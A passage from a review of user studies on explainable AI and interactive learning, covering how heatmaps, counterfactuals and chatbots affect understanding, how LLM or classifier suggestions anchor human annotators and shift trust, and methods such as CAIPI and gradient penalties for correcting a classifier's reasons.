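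The 200 participants looked at wavy curves. Each curve's class depended on one peak (class A) or valley (class B) that took up 15% of the curve's length. The rest was random and had similar ups and downs, so participants needed a heatmap to find the peak or valley that mattered. The heatmap showed its location but not the class. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classes of 20 more without feedback. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that peak or valley.

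| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than with fully correct heatmaps, by 14.6 and 16.5 percentage points. At 85% correctness, accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but the result was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, which includes both no loss and a loss greater than 10 points, the threshold Baer and colleagues had set for a meaningful loss.

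People's accuracy hardly changed between the 70% and 55% heatmaps, and Baer and colleagues take this to suggest a threshold somewhere above 70%. But accuracy with the 70% heatmaps was already close to chance, so it could not have fallen much further.

Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes correctly, a score that guessing would produce about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed near 50% accuracy. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 good predictors described the right one. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, since the curves were abstract and the answers short. But if any of them did believe in a wrong rule, it could not have been detected from their predictions alone.

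People also judged their own understanding poorly. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups did little better than guessing.

### When explanations improve understanding

Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their study can't show whether an explanation is better than none. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that almost no explainable AI papers check their claims with people. A 2024 survey cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) found that existing user studies often had inconsistent results for understanding.

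Some of the best results come from explanations that nearly reveal the answer. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a classifier's decisions from tables with five attributes, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. People who could see signed bars, showing how strongly each attribute counted towards either class, did significantly better than people who had never seen an explanation. But they could get the answer by adding up the bars, and this strategy best fitted the answers of everyone who saw them, except those who seemed to answer at random.

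Rawshan and colleagues found better evidence of learning when they took the explanations away. People who had trained with explanations still generally did better than people who had not, though which differences were significant varied between the three datasets. The study was designed to test a model of human reasoning, not to compare these groups directly. It also excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension test, so the benefits may not extend to users who find the display confusing.

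In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) also found that the best form of explanation depends on the data and on whether people can still see the explanation. They gave 340 people a summary of a whole classifier, either as a small decision tree or as a list of weights to multiply and add. For mushrooms, people predicted 78.7% of the classifier's decisions correctly with the tree in view, compared with 65.6% with the weights in view. Without the tree in view, accuracy fell to 63.9%. Weights were easier to remember for wines, whose classes depended more linearly on the attributes. People who had learned from weights got 72.3% right without them in view, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned from the tree.

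Counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different prediction, have also had mixed results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. In a loan task described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people understood the AI's information less well with counterfactuals than with no explanation.

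Explanations can also please people without teaching them anything. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start drawing a US state pension. One group received useful reasons, such as that people with long lifespans should start later. Another received empty statements, such as that the best age produces the most benefits, and a third received no explanation. All three groups then took a test without help.

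| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| None | 2.87 years |

The useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the empty ones. Errors were not significantly smaller than with no explanation (p = 0.073), although people who received useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. People were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. The task was easier in one respect than understanding a classifier, because the useful explanations taught sensible rules about pensions, whereas a classifier may follow a rule that makes no sense.

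Some people have read explanations more accurately when they could interact with them. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people static and interactive explanations of a bird classifier and found no significant difference in how well they felt they understood the model. However, static charts showing which bird parts had affected the prediction confused 16 participants, and six participants learned to read the charts more accurately by editing the bird and watching the prediction change.

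### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can read an explanation correctly and still conclude too much from it. For example, the clerk might see +0.25 for "water" and decide that the classifier will fail on kettle complaints that do not mention water, but nothing in the explanation supports that conclusion.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. One type of explanation, individual conditional expectation (ICE), was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied. All nine people used the curves to rank the features by their importance to the current score, often by assuming that the steepest curve mattered most. Another type listed each feature's contribution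 to the score, and four people thought it also showed how raising or lowering a feature would change the score.

More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When people saw three types of explanation side by side, they tended to rely on a favourite and treat any apparent agreement as confirmation. A chatbot that gave the right explanation for each question often did not correct the original mistake, because it did not explain why the first explanation could not answer the question.

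Xuan and colleagues then tested a chatbot that did, in an online experiment with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation with a brief description. A second could also question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question, and why. A third used the full Explanation Navigator, which also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". This table shows how often people gave that answer when it was correct:

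| | Feature contributions | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| With its limits stated | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| With its limits stated and a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped significantly, and adding a second explanation helped significantly more. On the questions that the feature contributions could answer, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with the limits stated and to 80.4% with the full system, so people who had used a chatbot were not answering "cannot tell" indiscriminately. Using it could have made them readier to give that answer, since the explanation could not answer 78% of the questions they had asked it.

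The chatbot groups also spent five or six minutes longer on the study. The test came straight afterwards, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. No group in the online experiment received a second explanation without a statement of the first one's limits, so the only evidence that a second explanation alone is not enough comes from the nine interviews.

### A misleading sample of the classifier's work

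Even someone who interprets every explanation correctly can misjudge a classifier if they see an unrepresentative set of predictions. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) point out that active learning can cause this because it rarely shows users the mistakes a model makes with high confidence.

Suppose the 800 wrong predictions with a score of 0.97 are complaints in which customers call their kettle a "jug", and the classifier confidently labels them "toaster". It labels another 3,600 complaints confidently and correctly, and is unsure about the remaining 600. It gets 60% of those 600 right at first and 95% after the clerk has answered some questions. Accuracy on all 5,000 complaints rises only from 79% to 83%. Because the clerk sees only these 600, the clerk underestimates the classifier's overall accuracy at first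 and overestimates it by the end.

Popordanoska and colleagues demonstrated the problem on an artificial dataset with 25 small clusters of red points surrounded by blue ones. After a few labels, the classifier correctly identified some of the red clusters but labelled the others blue with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting points around the clusters already found, and reached only a fraction of the rest.

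They propose showing the user a summary of the whole classifier and letting the user choose the examples. The system groups the data and shows a typical example from each group with the classifier's label. The user looks for a group with the wrong label and supplies a correctly labelled example from it. The system then retrains the classifier and updates the summary. In the complaint sorter, the clerk might see a typical "jug" complaint labelled "toaster" and correct it.

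In simulations, this method trained a much better classifier than uncertainty sampling or random selection did with the same number of labels. It also beat a method in which the user chose examples without a summary. The simulated user chose a group with m mistakes with probability proportional to exp(θm), where a higher θ means a more perceptive user. The summary improved the results considerably even with θ at 0.1, when the user was not very good at finding the worst group. At that setting, a user facing ten groups, one with ten mistakes and the others with none, would choose the faulty group 23% of the time, compared with 10% at random.

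However, if the chosen group contained a wrongly classified point, the simulated user always found one and labelled it correctly. A real user would have to spot the mistake, and in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment most people who chose their own examples lost track of what they had covered. The summary can also hide mistakes. In the simulation it had only ten groups, so it could not show all 25 red clusters separately.

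A simpler safeguard is to have the clerk check a random sample as well. A sample of 200 would include about 32 "jug" complaints, enough to reveal the problem, and would also give a fair estimate of overall accuracy. Popordanoska and colleagues argue that test data cannot replace a summary, which shows the user where the classifier goes wrong. But both methods can miss rare mistakes. If only five complaints used the word "jug", a random sample of 200 would miss them all 82% of the time, and a summary with ten groups would probably hide them too.

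## How seeing predictions and giving feedback changes the user

People label examples differently when they check a classifier's predictions than when they see only the examples, because a suggested label pulls their judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. Correcting a classifier's mistakes can also change how much people trust it. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately and in short experiments, so they know less about how the effects combine over many rounds of feedback.

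### Anchoring in active learning

Anchoring can improve labels if the predictions are more accurate than the annotator. Suppose a clerk working alone labels 80% of complaints correctly, but accepts 30% of the classifier's predictions without checking them. If 95% of the predictions are right, the clerk's accuracy rises to 84.5% (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8). But uncertainty sampling selects the complaints on which the classifier is least reliable. If only 55% of those predictions are right, the clerk's accuracy falls to 72.5%, even if these complaints are no harder for the clerk than the rest.

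*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested three displays with a classifier that learned as people answered. The 36 participants, recruited online, judged from census profiles whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group of 12 saw only the profile, a second also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a local explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the five features that counted most, plus a bar for the model's starting assumption that most people earn less. Participants first practised on 20 profiles with feedback and could consult a table of how often people with each characteristic earned more than $80,000.

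Each participant then answered 20 questions from an early model and 20 from a late one. The early model had seen only two labelled profiles. The late model had also received 200 correct labels from a simulated annotator. Both used uncertainty sampling and retrained after every answer. This table shows how often participants gave the correct label, and how often their label matched the model's prediction:

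| Display | Correct, early model | Correct, late model | Matched model, early | Matched model, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 66.7% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 47.9% |
| With prediction | 62.1% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| With prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 55.0% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

Participants were significantly less accurate with the late model. It could already classify the easy profiles, so it selected profiles of people whose job, education and marital status suggested different answers. The task was hard even for one of Ghai's co-authors, who knew the data well and agreed with the census only 75% of the time. Tiredness does not explain the difference between the models, because half of the participants worked with the late model first.

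People's labels matched the model's predictions more often when they could see the predictions, and more often still when they also saw explanations. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but Ghai and colleagues did not find a significant overall difference. Adding an explanation to the prediction made labels more accurate for people who had scored high in the practice round and less accurate for those who had scored low, and this difference was significant (p = 0.03). The low scorers also accepted more wrong predictions when they saw explanations. Knowing which jobs pay well probably helps people spot a bad reason, and without that knowledge they may take the bars in the explanation as evidence.

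With twelve people per group and accuracy around 60%, chance alone gives the difference between two groups a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, even if everyone is equally skilled. The largest difference between displays for the same model was 4.6 points, so the table cannot show which display produces the best labels. The finding about practice scores is even less certain because each group had only about six high scorers and six low scorers. Ghai and colleagues also tested several personal traits against several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

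Whatever people had seen, the early models ended up about equally accurate, improving by 12 to 14 points to between 64% and 67%, and the late ones stayed at 80% to 81%. This does not show that anchoring is harmless, because the late model already had 202 correct labels, and 20 more, right or wrong, could hardly change it.

### Explanations and trust

After each set of questions, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would trust the model in use. Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the model's quality.

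| Display | Trust in early model | Trust in late model |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 3.14 | 3.00 |
| With prediction | 3.83 | 2.71 |
| With prediction and explanation | 2.42 | 2.99 |

Only people who saw explanations trusted the late model more than the early one. Their change in trust differed significantly from that of people who saw only profiles (p = 0.03). Among people who saw predictions without explanations, average trust fell by more than a point, although the late model was much more accurate. They may have judged it by the predictions they saw, which were for the hardest cases.

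Explanations seem to have worked mainly by exposing the early model's faults. People who saw the explanations trusted the late model no more than people did who had never seen a prediction. The ratings also can't show whether people trusted the model the right amount, since nobody knows what score out of five is right for a model with 80% accuracy.

An explanation can therefore help someone judge the model as a whole and still lead them to accept a wrong prediction. It can also make the work less satisfying. Satisfaction averaged about 4.2 out of 5 with profiles only and 3.3 with explanations, and the drop was mainly among people who said they did not enjoy thinking hard.

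The display also affected the feedback people gave beyond the label. When participants who saw only predictions explained their judgements, most of their comments were about the person's job. Those who saw explanations commented on a wider range of features, and in 81 of their 258 comments they asked for a feature to count for more or less. Many of these comments were about features whose weight surprised them, such as marital status. The typical comment on weights mentioned only one feature.

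### Labels suggested by a language model

Much annotation now starts with labels from a large language model, which people then review. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice with 410 online annotators, mainly using 200 quotations from community discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as "not wanting to get the virus", applied to each quotation. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

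Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 (a model from 2023), either as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted among the answers. The human majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the display. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the themes were already highlighted.

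Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. On test questions with clear answers, they did about as well as those without suggestions, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether.

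Anchoring also made the language model look much better. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions changed the findings too. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in only four quotations, while those who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. A health department that used the second group's labels would draw a different conclusion about why people get vaccinated.

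The themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment cannot show which labels were better. Some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on labelling speakers' personal attributes in several languages, annotators working through large batches were usually right when they applied a label but often missed about half the cases where it belonged. That figure comes from texts chosen because people and models disagreed about them, so it probably exaggerates how much annotators miss in general.

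The suggestions probably did more than remind annotators of themes they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1. Llama's F1 score was 0.44 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. But the two models agreed only moderately with each other (F1 of 0.62). Each group of annotators had moved towards the model whose suggestions it saw, which is hard to explain if the suggestions only helped everyone find the same missing themes.

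Suggestions can save time in other tasks. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's suggested labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 short texts, then labelled without seeing suggestions. Working without them took about 50% longer, and the annotators agreed with each other slightly less. The project therefore kept the suggestions for the next 160 texts. But anchoring may explain the higher agreement, since two people pulled towards the same suggestion will agree more often even if it is wrong.

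### Who accepts wrong suggestions

A task with a definite answer makes it easier to tell useful advice from harmful anchoring. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people each check ten carbon dioxide emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. Participants believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers controlled which were right. In some conditions, people who flagged a wrong figure also had to supply the correct one.

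That extra work led people to accept more wrong suggestions. Offering some participants a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Asking users for the right answer gets more information from each correction, but it also makes agreeing the easiest response. The same would happen with a complaint form if the clerk could accept "kettle" with one click but had to pick a replacement from a long menu.

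Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A week before the task, participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues only measured these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics, such as a habit of checking carefully, could explain the result.

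Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research that found more systematic errors in labels people had reviewed than in labels they had produced unaided. Voting cannot remove a mistake that all the annotators share, so anchoring can do more damage than a similar number of random errors. Anchoring also raises the agreement scores that projects often use to check quality.

### Correcting mistakes and losing trust

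Interactive learning also changes people in a second way, which doesn't require a misleading prediction. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested whether correcting a system makes it seem worse than it is. They drew boxes around human faces in 90 images and showed the images to 153 people as a system's output. Eighteen of the images contained mistakes, with some faces left unboxed and some boxes drawn around other objects.

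Everyone reviewed three rounds of 30 images and said whether the system's result for each image was right. One group also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. These participants were told that the system would learn from their corrections, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The other group was told that its answers would go to the researchers. In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest, but everyone saw 18 mistakes in total.

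People who corrected boxes trusted the system less than people who only judged it, and they gave lower estimates of its accuracy (both p < 0.01). The effects were modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 4% of the variation in the accuracy estimates. They did not depend on whether the system improved, although participants noticed the changes in accuracy.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember. A correct result needs only a moment's attention, but the user has to draw a box around a missed face by hand, so mistakes take up more of the user's time. The researchers also consider a simpler explanation, that people resented the extra work. The experiment could not separate these explanations. It also could not separate the effect of correcting mistakes from the effect of believing that the system was learning, because the same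 group did both.

### Whether the act or the belief matters

In July 2026, the same team, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, reported three experiments on this question in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In all three, the system was right 80% of the time in every round and never learned from users' feedback.

The first study used the face images again, with 107 participants. In half of the conditions people corrected boxes, and in the other half they only judged them. Within each half, some people believed that the system was updating and others did not. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed than people who only judged them (p < 0.05). What people were told about updating made no significant difference to any measure. This supports the idea that people's opinion of the system falls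 because they correct its mistakes, not because they believe it is learning.

The evidence is weaker than it was in 2020, however. Honeycutt and colleagues summarise the result as lower trust and lower perceived accuracy, but neither difference was significant in this experiment. The p-value for estimated accuracy was at the threshold, 0.050. Two of the four conditions also reused data from 2020, so this was not an independent repeat. People who were told that the system was updating agreed only mildly that it used their feedback correctly (4.7 out of 7 on average), and a stronger belief might have had an effect.

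The other two experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system predicted each passage's subject and listed the five words that had counted most in the prediction. One group only reviewed the output. A second group corrected the subject when it was wrong, and a third also chose which five words should have counted. The last experiment repeated the second experiment with students and varied the order of the passages.

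| | Faces | Textbooks | Textbooks, order varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of type of feedback on estimated accuracy | p = 0.050 | p = 0.389 | p = 0.422 |
| Effect of type of feedback on trust | Not significant | p = 0.431 | p = 0.226 |
| Estimated accuracy from first round to last | Fell | Rose | Rose |

Giving feedback did not measurably lower users' opinion of the textbook system. In both textbook experiments, people in all groups thought the system was becoming more accurate, although it was not. Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the kind of feedback explains the difference between the face and textbook results. A face is either in the box or not, so fixing the box means correcting a faulty system's mistakes. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system to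 think as the user does.

One of the textbook groups does not fit this explanation neatly. The people who corrected only the subject were fixing clear mistakes, since every passage came from one of the two books, yet they rated the system no lower. Perhaps correcting a clear mistake damages trust only when it takes more effort than switching between two subjects, as drawing a box does. It may also matter that the textbook system showed its reasons and the face detector did not. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied how subjective the feedback was within a single experiment, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

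### Feedback that raises trust

Another study, *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020), found that feedback could have the opposite effect. It ran two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined using a classifier to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball, and reviewed 20 of its predictions. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. A third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third told the classifier which three words should count.

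In the first experiment, the classifier had learned from only 16 emails and was about 76% accurate. People who could give either kind of feedback were less frustrated with it and trusted it more than people who could give none. Explanations raised frustration and lowered trust. Users were therefore most frustrated and least trusting when they saw the classifier's poor reasons but couldn't respond to them.

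In the second experiment, the classifier had learned from 200 emails and was about 94% accurate. Explanations no longer made people more frustrated, and neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on trust by itself. Asking people for important words without showing them the classifier's own was the only combination that reliably lowered trust, compared with neither showing explanations nor asking for feedback.

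These results differ from the face-detection ones partly because the experiments compared different things. In both of Smith-Renner's experiments, everyone identified the classifier's mistakes, because even people who could not give it feedback told the researchers the correct label for each email. Only some participants could do anything about those mistakes. In the face experiments, everyone could report a mistake, but only some had to repair it. Being able to give the classifier feedback may raise trust, while having to repair its mistakes may lower it.

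The studies also asked different questions. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people whether they would trust the classifier to sort emails in future, after telling those who gave feedback that it would learn from their answers. Those people may have reported higher trust partly because they expected the classifier to improve. In the first experiment, people who suggested words trusted the classifier more than people who gave no feedback, but rated it as less accurate, which is closer to Honeycutt's result.

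### Expecting a model to learn when it cannot

Many participants also expected the classifier to improve without feedback. In the first experiment, 47% of the people who had given no feedback thought it would do better on a new set of emails, compared with 59% of those who had corrected labels and 76% of those who had suggested words.

Smith-Renner and colleagues also showed participants an email that the classifier had got wrong earlier and asked how it would label the email now. Of the people who had given feedback, 82% expected the classifier to get it right. So did 53% of the people who had given none, although nothing could have changed its answer. Only 13% of the no-feedback group explained that the classifier had nothing to learn from. Others assumed that such programs learn from their mistakes or get better with use.

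Explanations did not strengthen this belief, although Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected a classifier that gave reasons to seem capable of reflecting on them. Participants who gave feedback were right to expect an improvement. When the researchers later added each person's answers to the weak classifier, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words.

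Users who wrongly believe that a classifier corrects its own mistakes could reinforce those mistakes if the system counts an unchanged label as correct. In the Malmö experiment, for example, a preselected label that nobody changed went back into training. A clerk who expects the complaint sorter to correct itself might leave the wrong label "toaster" in place, and the sorter would then learn it as the clerk's answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people with this belief correct fewer mistakes.

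### How a changed user affects the next round

These effects could feed on one another. Suppose the complaint sorter shows its prediction with every query. It is right on 55% of the complaints it asks about, and the clerk, working alone, labels 80% correctly. This table shows what happens as the clerk accepts more of the predictions without checking, assuming two classes and no other change:

| Predictions accepted unchecked | Correct labels | Sorter's mistakes corrected | All predictions accepted |
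|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 56% | 67% |
| 60% | 65% | 32% | 81% |

As the clerk comes to trust the sorter more, the labels get worse and the sorter is trained on more of its own mistakes. The share of predictions the clerk accepts rises from 53% to 81%, although the sorter is still right only 55% of the time. A manager who judges the sorter by that share will think it has improved, and if the manager tells the clerk so, the clerk may check even less.

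Researchers have measured parts of this process. Schroeder and colleagues showed that suggestions change labels and that the changed labels make the model look better. The 2020 face experiment showed that correcting mistakes can lower trust. The effect of trust on the labels is less certain. Beck and colleagues found that people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions, but they measured attitudes people brought to the task, not attitudes changed by earlier rounds.

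None of these experiments followed the whole process. Honeycutt's face detector and Smith-Renner's classifier did not learn while people were using them. Ghai's models did, but each person gave only 20 labels, and the late model's previous labels had all come from a simulated annotator that made no mistakes. Beck and colleagues raise a concern about a longer loop, in which reviewed labels train the next generation of models, which then make the next suggestions, but they did not measure it.

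It is also uncertain whether the loop makes the labels better or worse. A clerk who has lost trust in the sorter might check each prediction more carefully, which would improve the labels, but might also stop using the sorter or reject correct predictions. In the table, the labels improve whenever the clerk accepts fewer predictions without checking them, because the clerk is more accurate than the sorter on these complaints. If the sorter were right 95% of the time, the same loss of trust would make the labels worse.

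A change in how people feel does not necessarily change the quality of their feedback. Explanations of the weak email classifier made participants more frustrated, but their feedback improved it by almost the same amount as feedback from people who saw no explanations. The difference was less than 0.2 percentage points. The explanations may have slightly affected which words people suggested. When the classifier showed its top three words, 28% of people's suggestions were already among them, compared with 21% when it did not.

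### Keeping an independent judgement

The most direct way to limit anchoring is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* describes a project in which annotators answered first and could then use the model's labels to find things they had missed. If the system keeps the person's answers from before and after seeing the model's, it also records when people changed their minds. Asking first loses the time that suggestions can save, because the person has to think through every example alone.

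A quicker check is to hide the prediction for a random tenth of the queries. If labelling without suggestions takes 50% longer, as it did in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, hiding them adds only 5% to the total time. In the example above, the labels of a clerk who accepted 30% of predictions unchecked would match 67% of the visible predictions and 53% of the hidden ones. With 2,000 queries, the 200 hidden predictions would be enough to distinguish this gap from chance.

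The gap would show how strongly the display influences the clerk, but not whether it makes the labels more or less accurate. To find that out, the company would need trustworthy labels for some complaints from both groups, so it could compare the clerk's accuracy with and without the prediction visible.

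## Letting users correct a classifier's reasons

In ordinary active learning, a user who sees the classifier give a correct label for a bad reason cannot correct the reason, because the system accepts only labels. Explanatory interactive learning also lets the user mark features the classifier should not have used. These explanation corrections can fix faults that labels do not, but they require the user to know what the classifier should rely on.

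### A fault that labels cannot fix

Suppose kettle owners complain through a web form that adds the word "webform" to every message, while toaster owners send emails. A classifier that sorts complaints by product can label every one correctly by checking only for "webform". More labels don't help, because each new complaint fits the same rule. Uncertainty sampling doesn't help either, because the classifier assigns high confidence to its labels. The fault appears only when the company opens the form to toaster owners.

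*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a medical case in which a model for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk of readmission to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had better outcomes because they had received better care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have put patients with asthma at risk.

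### Turning a correction into training examples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method called CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes. It uses LIME to explain each prediction, though other methods would also work. In the complaint sorter, one round would go like this:

1. The system selects a complaint, for instance by uncertainty sampling.
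2. The classifier predicts the product.
3. LIME lists the words that counted most.
4. The clerk checks both. If the label is wrong, the clerk supplies the right one. If the label is right but some of the words are irrelevant, the clerk marks those words.
5. For each marked word, the system makes a set number of copies of the complaint, changes or removes the word in each, and keeps the label. These copies are called counterexamples.
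6. The system adds the complaint and the counterexamples to the labelled set and retrains the classifier.

In CAIPI, the clerk corrects the classifier's reasons only when its label is right. When the label is wrong, the clerk gives only the correct label, on the assumption that the reasons are wrong too.

Suppose the classifier adds 3 points for "webform" and 0.5 each for "water" and "boil", then subtracts 1.5. A positive total means "kettle". The clerk marks "webform" as irrelevant, and the system makes a copy of the text without that word.

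| Text | Score | Prediction | Label in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webform: water won't boil | 2.5 | Kettle | Kettle |
| Water won't boil | −0.5 | Toaster | Kettle |

The classifier gets the copy wrong, so retraining pushes it to give more weight to words such as "water" and "boil".

The copy doesn't fully break the link, however, because "webform" still appears only in kettle complaints. The retrained classifier may therefore keep treating the word as a sign of a kettle. Toaster complaints with the word added would fix this, but the clerk has no way to ask for them. LIME explains a prediction by the words present in the complaint, so "webform" never appears in the explanation of an emailed toaster complaint.

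### Penalising the wrong feature

Ross and colleagues had earlier proposed changing the training process instead of the data. Their method uses input gradients, which measure how much the classifier's output would change if one feature changed slightly. A person marks the features that should not matter, and training penalises large gradients for them. It minimises

L = −Σ y(n,k) · log p(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) · G(n,d)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

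The first term penalises wrong answers. p(n,k) is the predicted probability that example n belongs to class k, and y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term penalises wrong reasons. A(n,d) is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. G(n,d) is the gradient, with respect to feature d, of the sum of log p(n,k) over all classes. The third term discourages large values of the model's parameters, θ.

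If the classifier above is a logistic-regression model, its score of 2.5 gives a probability of 0.92. With two classes, G is (1 − 2p) times the feature's weight. For "webform", G is about −2.5, so the penalty is 6.5 before multiplying by λ₁. If training halves the weight of "webform" and the weights of other words change to keep the score at 2.5, the penalty falls to 1.6.

The usual way to set λ₁ would be to try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. That fails here because the held-out complaints also contain "webform", so a classifier that ignored the word would seem less accurate. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their test, a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the model's accuracy to that of guessing.

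The penalty requires a model with gradients, such as a neural network, while CAIPI works with any classifier. Both apply each correction to a single example, so the clerk can rule out "water" in one complaint without ruling it out in all of them.

### Tests with planted flaws

Both methods work well when the corrections are right. Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on images without patches. Penalising the gradients in the patches restored the original accuracy.

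Teso and Kersting repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small photos of clothing. The network got 48% of the test images right without corrections and 82% when each training image had one counterexample with the patch in a random shade. The gradient penalty reached 85%, and more counterexamples per image did slightly better.

A program supplied these corrections for every training image, which would be a huge job for a person, but far fewer may be enough. In a test on small coloured grids, Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to another by annotating about 1,000 examples, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

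The effect of corrections also depends on the type of classifier. Teso and Kersting used the same grids, in which two different rules each fitted every label. Corrections hardly affected a support vector machine that spread its weight over many features, but a version that concentrated its weight on a few moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

They also tested whether explanations help people judge what a classifier has learned. Seventeen students on a deep-learning course were told that an image of nine black or white squares was positive if both top corners were white. They then saw three training sessions of five rounds each. The images and predictions were the same every time, with three wrong predictions followed by two right ones, and only the explanations differed. This table shows how many students answered "yes" to each question:

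| Explanations | Did it learn to classify correctly? | Did it learn the right rule? | Would you like to test it on ten more images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Settled on the right squares | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| Never settled on the right squares | 29% | 12% | 41% |

The explanations moved the students' beliefs in the right direction. But this was an easy case, because the students already knew the rule and only had to check whether the highlighted squares matched it. They didn't correct anything, so the questionnaire does not show whether people can supply the corrections CAIPI needs.

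### A perfect oracle for reasons

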